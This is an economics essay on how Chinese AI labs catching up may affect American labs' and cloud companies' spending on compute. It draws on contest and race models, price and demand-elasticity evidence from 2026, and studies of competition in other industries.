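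This is why it matters how Chinese labs have caught up. Distillation alone can't put a Chinese lab ahead, but better training methods could if the lab also got enough chips. American labs should therefore worry more about Moonshot's efficiency gains than about what it learned from American models, though their executives may be no better than outsiders at telling the two apart.

A close rival can also give the leader a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI systems. In the model, the advantage of moving first can make firms release too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free. A lab that expects Chinese developers to publish their methods might likewise put off some of its own research.

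### Escaping a level rival

In another group of models, firms compete for profits from selling products instead of for a single prize. A firm decides whether to innovate by comparing its profit before and after. Suppose a lab that is clearly in front earns 10 and would earn 12 if it doubled its lead. Two level labs that undercut each other's prices earn 2 each. The lab in front gains 2 from its next advance, while a level lab gains 8 by getting in front, so the incentive to innovate is four times as large once a rival has caught up.

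Aghion, Harris and colleagues developed this idea, which they call the escape-competition effect, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), and Aghion, Bloom and colleagues extended it in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). The effect applies to level firms. A trailing firm that earns nothing would gain only 2 by drawing level if level firms earn 2 each, but it would gain 5 if weaker competition let them earn 5 each. Tougher competition therefore encourages innovation by firms that are neck and neck and discourages it by those that trail. In the 2005 model, innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

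In the 2001 paper's model, firms can also copy one another. A little imitation speeds up growth because it brings rivals level more often, so they spend more time trying to pull ahead. Too much imitation slows growth because a brief lead isn't worth the investment. Distillation is a form of imitation. If it lets Chinese labs catch up after six months, American labs may still find a new model worth building, but if it took a week, they might not. No one has worked out whether imitation at today's lag of a few months speeds up growth or slows it.

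In the example, the lab that used to earn 10 now earns 2, so it has more reason to invest but less profit to invest with. This may not matter for a while to companies the size of Google or Microsoft, which make most of their money elsewhere, but labs that depend on outside funding have to persuade investors. The lower margin can also make a firm more careful about costs. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) extend their model of AI and renewable energy and find that competition between two AI developers makes them more sensitive to energy costs, unless the market is so large that margins stay high.

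Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply a related idea to AI companies. They assume that customers care about how good a model is relative to its competitors. A rival's advance then reduces the value of a firm's existing models, even though they work as well as before, and the firm has to keep investing to maintain its position. They call this the Red Queen Effect. Under this assumption, a Chinese advance puts pressure on every American lab whose customers could switch, including labs that aren't in the lead.

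Cloud companies face a milder version of the same problem. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), part of their capital spending is defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model makers. The paper also notes that such spending can destroy value if the new capacity earns too little. A cloud company can have good reason to build a data centre that is a poor investment by itself, to avoid losing that business. But the business would mostly go to another American cloud company, whichever country's models are best.

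### Building early to keep rivals out

In all the models so far, the leader responds to a rival that is already close. A leader might instead build before the rival gets close, to make catching up unprofitable. Spence proposed this in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), where an established firm holds more capacity than it needs so that it can threaten to raise output and push down prices. Dixit added in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that the threat is believable only if using the extra capacity would be profitable once a price war had begun.

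A numerical example illustrates Dixit's argument. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. Capacity costs 30 per unit to build and output costs 10 per unit to produce, so a firm that has not built yet would spend 40 per unit in total. A newcomer also has to pay 125 to set up. With no threat of entry, the established firm would build 30 units and make a profit of 900. But if it built 30, a newcomer could sell 15 units and make a profit of 100 after its set-up cost, and the established firm's profit would drop to 450.

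If the established firm builds 38 units of capacity instead, it has already paid for them and will want to use them all, even against a competitor. The newcomer could then sell only 11 units, which would earn it 121, less than the 125 it needs. It therefore stays out, and the established firm makes 836. The threat of a rival has raised the established firm's investment by 27%, and it uses all of its capacity.

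The strategy needs spending that a firm can't take back and that rivals can see. A finished data-centre building meets both conditions. Servers meet them less well, because companies such as Amazon order them late. Anthropic's contracts also meet them only partly. The company must pay for most of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but it can leave most of the xAI deal at short notice.

The theory has a more basic weakness when applied to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are already in the market, so American companies can't keep them out by building now. At most, they could discourage them from growing, and export rules already do much to limit that growth by restricting the chips Chinese labs can buy. An American company can most plausibly deter other American companies, which compete with it for the same chips, sites and power.

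If some companies build for this reason, their spending would rise when they expect a rival to get close, perhaps years before it does. Flat spending guidance after a Chinese release would then be weak evidence against an effect, since the companies might have already reacted. That makes the theory hard to test and easy to invoke after the fact.

### Models of the AI race from 2026

Several economists have modelled the AI race, mostly to study safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds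 against a rival by 2.5. But speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs.

In the model, racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, they would take 69 months. Only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the one-half share, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until labs would choose that share. The comparison shows how strongly the prize must motivate labs if they race that fast, but not whether they do.

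In the main version of Gan's model, each lab puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. In the simple contest, by contrast, a fourth firm makes the others cut back. Much of the difference comes from how Gan treats risk. He keeps the industry's total risk at a given speed the same however many labs there are, so each new lab leaves the others responsible for a smaller share of it, and they worry less about going fast. If each lab adds its own risk instead, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three labs, and a fourth can reduce the share of compute that each puts into capability research.

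In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so the difference between 18 and 69 months comes entirely from how labs use their chips, not from extra capital spending. Labs in the model can't order more machines, but a real lab that moved half its compute into research might do so to keep serving its customers, and that order would show up in a cloud company's accounts.

Another of Gan's results points against the claim. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Very fast copying by Chinese labs might weaken the incentive to race in a similar way. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals and notes that real open releases come with a lag, which lets the publisher keep part of its head start.

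*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, here as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm shifts a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms join. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

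In this model, a Chinese lab that becomes competitive would count as one more firm. The American firms would speed up by neglecting safety rather than buying more chips, because the industry's resources are fixed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, which suggests that firms would want to buy more compute if they could. How much more would depend on its price, which the model does not include.

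In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite, that development costs nothing. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and a maximum. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both firms always race at full speed, whatever the gap between them, so a rival's progress can't make the leader go faster.

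When the risk of disaster is high, the firms restrain themselves without any agreement. Two firms that start level earn more by advancing only as fast as safety does than by racing forever if the risk is above a threshold. The threshold equals the growth in profits from advancing together multiplied by the speed they give up. For example, if each unit of joint progress raises profits by 10%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the threshold is a 5% risk of disaster per unit of time. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumed that a firm that stops can never restart. It found that if firms can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each may keep going in the hope that the other gives up first.

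Secrecy makes restraint harder in the newer model too. If a lab can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from secretly speeding up. An American lab that suspects a Chinese rival of holding back something better may act as if the gap were smaller than it appears from public scores.

Fudenberg and Koh mostly have companies in mind, but they think their results might also apply to the US and China. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the race between the two countries. In its model, each side decides whether to speed up by weighing the benefits of being first against dangers such as loss of control or war. The analysis suggests that both sides will continue to have reasons to speed up. But because the model treats speeding up as a yes-or-no choice, it can't show whether a four-month gap would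 lead to more spending than an eight-month gap.

The gap changes the leader's behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up with it. If the rival catches up first, both firms pause when they are still fairly close to the threshold and race on only when they are far beyond it.

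## What cheap rival models do to revenue and to demand for compute

Most of these models hold the prize, V, fixed while the rival catches up, which is probably wrong for AI. A lab that matches an American model will sell its own version, often for less, and may let anyone download it, so the profit from leading shrinks. Whether the leader still spends more depends on how much of the prize is left.

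### How much the prize can shrink

In the two-firm contest, the leader spends 16% of the prize when a, the effectiveness of the rival's spending, is 0.25, 22.2% when a is 0.5, and 25% when a is 1. If a rises from 0.5 to 1, an 11% smaller prize cancels the increase in the leader's spending. If a rises from 0.25 to 0.5, it takes a 28% smaller prize.

The other contests have their own limits:

| What changes | Leader's spending if the prize stays the same | Loss of prize that cancels the rise |
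|---|---|---|
| a rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.16V to 0.222V | 28% |
| a rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.222V to 0.25V | 11% |
| a rises from 0.75 to 1 | 0.245V to 0.25V | 2% |
| A rival short of chips doubles its effective spending from 1% to 2% of V | 0.09V to 0.121V | 40% |
| The leader in a two-round race loses its lead | 0.141V to 0.25V | 44% |
| A fourth equal firm joins three | 0.222V to 0.188V | None, since spending falls anyway |

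The claim that a narrowing gap raises spending is most robust when the rival has few chips or the race is nearly over. If the developers are nearly equal, a small loss of profit is enough to make a narrowing gap reduce spending instead.

Fast copying can easily cause a loss of that size. Suppose customers use a new model for a year, and it earns its lab $1 billion a month in profit until a rival matches it and $300 million a month after that. The lab earns $9.2 billion if its lead lasts eight months and $6.4 billion, or 30% less, if it lasts four. If being matched reduced monthly profit by only 30% instead of 70%, halving the lead would still reduce total profit by 11%.

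Not every loss of profit weakens the incentive, though. In the earlier example of escaping a level rival, the leading lab earned 10 and level labs earned 2 each, so getting in front was worth 8. If cheap rivals reduce what level labs earn, say from 5 to 2, the value of getting in front rises from 5 to 8. If they reduce what the leader earns, say from 10 to 5 because its lead ends sooner, that value falls from 8 to 3. People who disagree about cheap Chinese models often disagree about which of these profits falls.

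### The argument that open models deter investment

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out. In a post on X that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that in the end they "deter further AI capex". He refined this in the debate that followed, according to cloudmagazin (2026), saying that open models spread capable AI to users about as fast as closed ones do but slow progress at the frontier, because nobody has a reason to put billions into the next training run if a free competitor soon matches every leading model.

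Interconnects' *Kimi K3* agrees with him and describes how closed labs would end up with less money to invest. Strong open models reduce these labs' margins, which leaves them less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect the labs to be worth less in the long run, so the labs raise less in their next funding rounds. But Interconnects doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. It also welcomes the slower pace because it gives more time to solve safety problems.

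OpenAI has an interest here because it sells closed models that open ones undercut. In the same post, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually find it best to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models, for example through official warnings about possible backdoors, which he said "needn't be that well justified". Such a policy would help OpenAI, his employer. But a company that needs investors gains little by telling them that free software threatens its returns, which makes that claim somewhat more credible.

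Some of what Ball wrote about K3 weakens his case. He found the model "very token hungry" (it writes a lot of text to finish a task) and doubted that it was cheap to run. He also thought that few people would pay for Chinese models that trail the frontier. If both are true, K3 did little to reduce the payoff from building frontier models. onusoz objected to the word "decelerationist", remarking sarcastically that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. The objection is fair as a point about progress, but published methods could speed up research and still make it less profitable.

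### What happened to prices

If Ball is right, prices should fall as Chinese labs get closer to American ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured what each model cost per task on its index when K3 came out, and did the same for the American models released that month.

| Model | Lab | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
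| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model closest to it in ability, but it cost much more than Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that labs bill by) for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. So its prices moved toward those of frontier labs as its models got closer to theirs in ability. GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier, but then Meta and OpenAI undercut it, and Grok 4.5 offered a higher score for a cent less.

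K3 soon looked expensive compared with OpenAI's models. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists K3 at $1.15 per task and Sol at $0.26, with both at their lowest effort setting. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of what Artificial Analysis (2026) calls the cost-per-task frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and score.

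On 30 July, two weeks after K3's release, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%, but left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that labs often wait months after a launch before cutting prices, while OpenAI waited three weeks. It also lists cheap Chinese open-weight models among the pressures on OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI attributed the price cut to efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewritten software cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and that experiments made it generate tokens more than 15% more efficiently. Together these lower the cost by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have had other savings that it didn't quantify or accepted a thinner margin on Luna. If Luna uses as many tokens per task as before, the cut brought it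 to about 4 cents per task, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored seven points lower. That looks like a response to DeepSeek's prices, although Meta's and SpaceXAI's cheap models were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform, paid 68 cents per million tokens in early September, down 41% from a March peak of $1.15, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI's average price fell 38% after 1 August, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Labs had cut prices, and customers had moved to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from an August peak of 53% to 45% in early September.

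Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but finds almost no steady decline for flagships. Statistical tests show a break in the price trend in May 2024, and Du attributes the faster price falls after it more to competition than to technology. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index that month, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the date whose competition mattered.

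### Who lost customers

Chinese models have taken a large share of use in some places and very little in others. In July 2026 they held the top five spots by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) puts their share of the platform's traffic above 60%. Shares on the platform can change quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models handled about 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025 and 25% that December.

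OpenRouter is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its revenue at $140 million a year and its fee at about 5%, which implies that customers spend roughly $2.8 billion a year on models through it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter.

Token counts overstate what the Chinese labs earn. The software company Vercel runs a similar service, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but received only 14% of the spending. Their average token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a closed model's. Anthropic received 64% of all spending on the service that month, and at least 61% every month since December.

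Few ordinary businesses had switched to Chinese models. Ramp can't count the companies using them directly, so it counts those paying for platforms like OpenRouter. This overstates the number because these platforms also sell closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts the share at 5.8% of AI-buying businesses in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. By August it was 6.4%. These businesses are heavy users, with a median bill of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for AI-buying businesses in general. Since 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, they seem for now to be buying cheap models in addition to American ones.

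However, a rival can push down prices without taking many customers if the leader cuts first. In the same analysis, Ramp argued that broad price cuts hadn't happened partly because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't losing much business. The 80% cut to Luna's price came soon afterwards. Ramp still says that adoption of Chinese or open models isn't driving the fall in prices. Its adoption figures support that, but they don't rule out that OpenAI cut prices to keep adoption of those models low.

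The evidence on revenue is thinner. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, which Roytburg's article attributes to a larger market share. K3 came out in mid-July, so it did no visible damage at first, but almost all of July came before the price cuts. In August, AI spending per employee at the top 1% of Ramp's customers fell 9.7%, to $7,205 a month. These firms bring in most of the labs' business revenue, but there are few of them, and many engineers take August off. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October, spending across Ramp's customers had reached a new peak, 1.65% above September. At that monthly pace, spending would grow about 22% over a year, while the big companies' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year.

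Revenue did not collapse, but businesses have become less willing to buy the best model whatever it costs. On Vercel, Claude Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Most of that money stayed with Anthropic because customers moved to its Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* interpreted the weak demand for Fable 5 as a sign of a ceiling on what businesses will pay, and doubted that labs could stay far enough ahead to raise that ceiling while open models are only months behind.

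OpenAI's next release, GPT-6 Astra, did better. It cost twice as much per token as Sol, and within two days of arriving on Vercel in September it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Customers will evidently still pay more for a clearly better model, which weakens Ball's argument. They may not do so for long, however. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025, before K3 existed, a leading model on OpenRouter typically kept first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI all led at some point that year, so competition among American developers was already keeping leads short.

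### When cheaper AI raises the demand for compute

The usual reply to Ball is that lower prices increase use so much that demand for compute grows. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's use of coal. In June, Rogelberg (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

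The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a better method cuts the compute that a task needs to a tenth, and the price falls in proportion. Customers then run 10ᵉ times as many tasks. If e is 1.2, they run 15.8 times as many and compute use rises by a factor of 1.58. If e is 0.8, they run 6.3 times as many and compute use falls to 0.63 of its old level. When the cost of a task falls to a fraction c of its old level, compute use is multiplied by c to the power (1−e), so it rises only if e is above 1.

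Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profit margins. Each task then needs as much compute as before, so every extra task adds to compute use. The table shows what happens when the price halves.

| Elasticity (e) | Revenue | Compute use if efficiency halved the price | Compute use if thinner margins halved the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | × 0.87 | × 1.74 |
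| 1.0 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | × 1.15 | × 2.30 |

A given price cut has the same effect on revenue whether it comes from thinner margins or greater efficiency, because customers respond only to the price. If it comes from thinner margins, the compute needed to serve customers rises as long as lower prices increase demand at all. If it comes from greater efficiency, the compute needed rises only if demand is very responsive to price.

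Luna's price cut probably combined the two. If compute per task fell by 30% and the price by 80%, customers would run five times as many tasks at an elasticity of 1, and compute use would rise 3.5-fold. Compute use would rise at any elasticity above about 0.22. This assumes the extra tasks are new. When a customer moves existing work from Sol to Luna, compute use falls because Luna is a smaller model.

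### What researchers have measured

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate of the price elasticity of demand. Many companies host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices, so the researchers could compare hosts' daily sales while holding model quality constant. Across 32,539 daily observations, a simple comparison that ignored differences between models gave an elasticity of 0.55. Controlling for those differences raised it to 1.08, and the researchers' preferred version gave 1.11. With its margin of error, that last estimate ranges from about 0.7 to 1.5, so it doesn't establish whether the elasticity is above 1.

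It also overstates how much total use responds to price. If one host cuts its price and takes customers from another, its sales rise a lot while total use stays the same. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The researchers therefore concluded that a market-wide rebound is unlikely in the short run, but left open a rebound over several years, because companies take time to decide how to use AI. Two of the four worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, companies that would profit from a rebound, so their doubts deserve some extra weight.

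Another OpenRouter study, *State of AI* (2026), found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate is almost certainly too low because the study compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price.

OpenRouter ran something closer to an experiment from 27 July to 14 August 2026, when it offered Terra and Luna at half price. Combined with OpenAI's own cuts, this made Terra 60% cheaper than at launch and Luna 90% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 11% for Sol, which had no discount at the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

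But most of this growth came from customers switching from other models. About three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other labs, and the rest from OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's total tokens nearly doubled while its share of the platform rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75, so total use of the platform grew by only about a tenth. Total use had already been growing quickly. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so some of their growth came from customers discovering them. In the six days after the discounts ended, daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during the discounts, even though both cost twice as much.

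One estimate of a market-wide price elasticity above 1 comes from a simulation. Zhang and Zhang halved the price of AI in their model, and total token use grew by enough to raise spending. They describe this as confirming the Jevons paradox, but the model's assumptions determine how strongly its customers respond. The simulation is most useful for suggesting why the response might be large. When compute gets cheaper, customers in the model also switch to more elaborate ways of using it, so each job takes more compute.

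According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a given level of ability kept falling in 2025, but customers kept switching to better models, so the average price they paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. In mid-2026 many businesses stopped switching to better models, and the average price fell. The long-run price elasticity of demand could well be above 1, but the strong growth in AI use doesn't prove it, since the models also became able to do more. In the months after a price cut, which is when a Chinese release would have to affect budgets, the market-wide elasticity is probably below 1.

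### Labs and clouds

Cheap rivals can cut a lab's profit while raising a cloud company's sales. Suppose a lab charges $1 for a task that uses 40 cents of compute, which it rents from a cloud company, and it sells 100 tasks. It takes in $100, pays $40 for compute and has $60 left. A rival then forces it to halve its price, and with a demand elasticity of 1 it sells 200 tasks. It still takes in $100, but now pays $80 for compute and has $20 left. The lab's profit on these sales has fallen by two-thirds, while the cloud company's sales to the lab have doubled.

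The cloud company gains only if the lab would not have spent the lost $40 on compute too. Labs spend a great deal on research, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers. If a lab uses 30% of its compute to serve customers and that amount doubles, a 43% cut in the other 70% cancels the gain. When labs put everything they earn into compute, cloud sales depend on the labs' revenue and whatever investors add. Ball's worry therefore applies to cloud companies too, but with a delay, because labs such as Anthropic have signed contracts that run for years.

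Open-weight models shift compute in the same direction. Many companies can host the same model, and by late 2025 some popular ones had more than 20 hosts. These hosts compete on price, so almost all of what customers pay goes to chips and electricity. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same measured ability. Part of that difference is margin that a closed lab would have spent on its next training run.

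American cloud companies can also earn money from Chinese models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which any company with enough chips could serve the customers it had turned away. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have far more chips than Moonshot. A strong Chinese model with open weights can therefore add to their sales, while a model that only Moonshot can run mostly takes business from their American customers.

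How much a cloud company gains from cheaper AI depends on what it sells. If it rents out servers, a lower token price doesn't reduce the rent it collects, at least not immediately. If it resells a lab's model for a percentage of the price, its income per token falls with the price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon passed on OpenAI's cuts the same day. If Amazon earns a percentage on Luna, whose price fell by 80%, it needs five times the volume to earn the same amount. OpenRouter has so far made up for lower income per token with higher volume. Its income per token has fallen by about 60%, according to Sacra, but its revenue was growing 29% a month.

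The large clouds also had more demand than they could meet. *There's not enough AI*, an investor's blog post, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying in the second quarter of 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained". Amazon's Andy Jassy expected the shortage to last through 2027. While the shortage lasts, other customers will take any machines freed by a fall in the compute needed per task. Smaller companies that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants, such as CoreWeave's competitors, have less protection. Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices keep falling, according to Roytburg.

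Google could earn more from renting computing capacity to Anthropic but less from selling its own models. More efficient models would save Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, money on running AI in its products. But a free model as good as Meta's own would weaken the case for spending so much to be a leading lab.

A rebound requires only a lower price, not a race. Use would have grown just as much if OpenAI had cut Luna's price in a world without Chinese labs. The July prices also did not follow the capability gap. K3, the closest Chinese model, cost nearly as much as Sol, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16 points behind the leader, cost 4 cents a task. Chinese labs contribute to a rebound only to the extent that they make prices fall sooner than American competition would have. Even then, companies would order the extra compute to serve customers who use more AI. A lab afraid of losing its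 lead would instead order more compute for research and training, whatever had happened to prices.

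## What closer competition did in other industries

The contest models and the price evidence both allow American spending to rise or fall as Chinese labs catch up. Studies of how rivals affected research and investment in other industries are also mixed. When competition gets tougher, firms that are level with a rival tend to do more research, and weak firms tend to do less. The closest parallel to the AI race is Intel's long rivalry with AMD, which mostly goes against the claim that a narrowing gap speeds up spending. The best support for that claim comes from the Cold War, when the spender was a government.

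### British industry and a laboratory test

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tested its inverted-U theory on 311 companies listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It measured competition by profit margins, taking thin margins as a sign of tough competition.

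Patenting peaked in industries with an average margin of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample. The estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin produced 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin produced 31% fewer. The curve relating patents to margins was steeper in industries where firms had similar productivity, as the theory predicts.

Margins are an imperfect measure of competition because a successful invention also raises them. The researchers therefore looked at changes in competition that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and the curve barely changed. The main weakness for the AI question is that the curve measures patents rather than spending. When the researchers used R&D spending instead, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant,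 partly because British companies did not have to report R&D before 1990. Their theory also assumes that a leader does no research, since its follower would automatically copy the previous step. The study therefore shows little about how a leader reacts when a follower gets closer.

Laboratory experiments can come closer than company records to showing what the same firm would have done under different conditions. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which participants paid for R&D to move their technology up one step at a time. When the researchers increased competition by reducing what firms with equal technology earned, those firms spent significantly more on R&D, while trailing firms spent less.

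This resembles a price war between labs with equally good models, so it supports the idea that low-priced rivals push evenly matched American labs to do more research. But participants in the experiment didn't have to persuade investors to fund them after their profits fell. The experiment also varied the profits of evenly matched firms rather than the distance between a leader and its follower.

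### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

Chinese manufacturers expanded rapidly in Western markets in the 1990s and 2000s, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Two teams of economists studied how Western firms responded and reached opposite conclusions.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. They used the removal of European quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing to separate the effect of imports from other changes. They attributed 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports. About half of that came from firms upgrading their own technology, and the rest from workers moving to more advanced firms.

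*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied American listed companies from 1991 to 2007. To isolate the part of import growth that came from China's own expansion, it used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. The table shows what each team's estimates imply for a ten-point rise in Chinese competition. The teams defined competition differently, so their estimates are comparable in sign but not in size.

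| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of Chinese competition | China's share of an industry's imports | Chinese imports relative to the industry's US market |
| Patents | +3.2% | −13.5% |
| R&D spending | +12% | −9.5% |
| Capital | – | −12.8% |
| Jobs | Fell | −7.5% |
| Profitability | Fell | Fell |

Of the two studies' results, the American figure for capital is the closest to a measure of capital spending. It shows slower growth rather than a decline, because the average firm's capital still grew by 56% over each eight-year period.

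The European result on patents is in dispute. Campbell and Mau (2021), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in one of its robustness checks, and correcting them left the link between Chinese imports and patents no longer statistically significant. They also objected that the original paper handled firms with no patents by adding one to every firm's count before taking logarithms, which distorts small numbers. If a firm goes from two patents to one, its output halves, but the adjusted count falls by only a third, from three to two. The firms that competed with China had few patents, so if patenting was falling everywhere, their decline would have looked smaller than it was.

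Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. The others cover productivity, computer use, and the shift of jobs towards advanced firms. That is a fair defence of the paper as a whole, but the evidence on patents is still weak.

The American result depends on how researchers treat computers and chemicals. Patenting by computer companies was booming before Chinese imports arrived, and imports then grew fastest in that industry. Without an adjustment for this, the link between imports and patents in the 1990s looks slightly positive. After adjusting, Autor and colleagues found a clear negative effect, and a similar one when they compared each period with the trend before 1991. A comparison of AI spending before and after Kimi K3 also needs to account for any existing trend.

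Autor's team suggested that the inverted U could explain the difference between the continents. The gap between the best and worst firms in an industry is wider in the US than in Europe, so more American firms may have been trailing, and tougher competition discourages trailing firms. Their data partly support this. Chinese imports had almost no effect on patents at firms with more capital per worker than their industry's average, but each extra point of imports cut patents by 2.4% at the rest. Less profitable, less productive and more indebted firms also did worse, but those differences could be due to chance.

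They also noted that Europe's trade with China was more balanced, so the shock there may have been milder. Bloom's team offered another mechanism, in which imports make old products unprofitable, and this frees workers and equipment to develop new ones. Something similar could happen in AI. If a Chinese model takes customers from an American lab, the lab could use its spare chips to do more research without anyone buying more chips.

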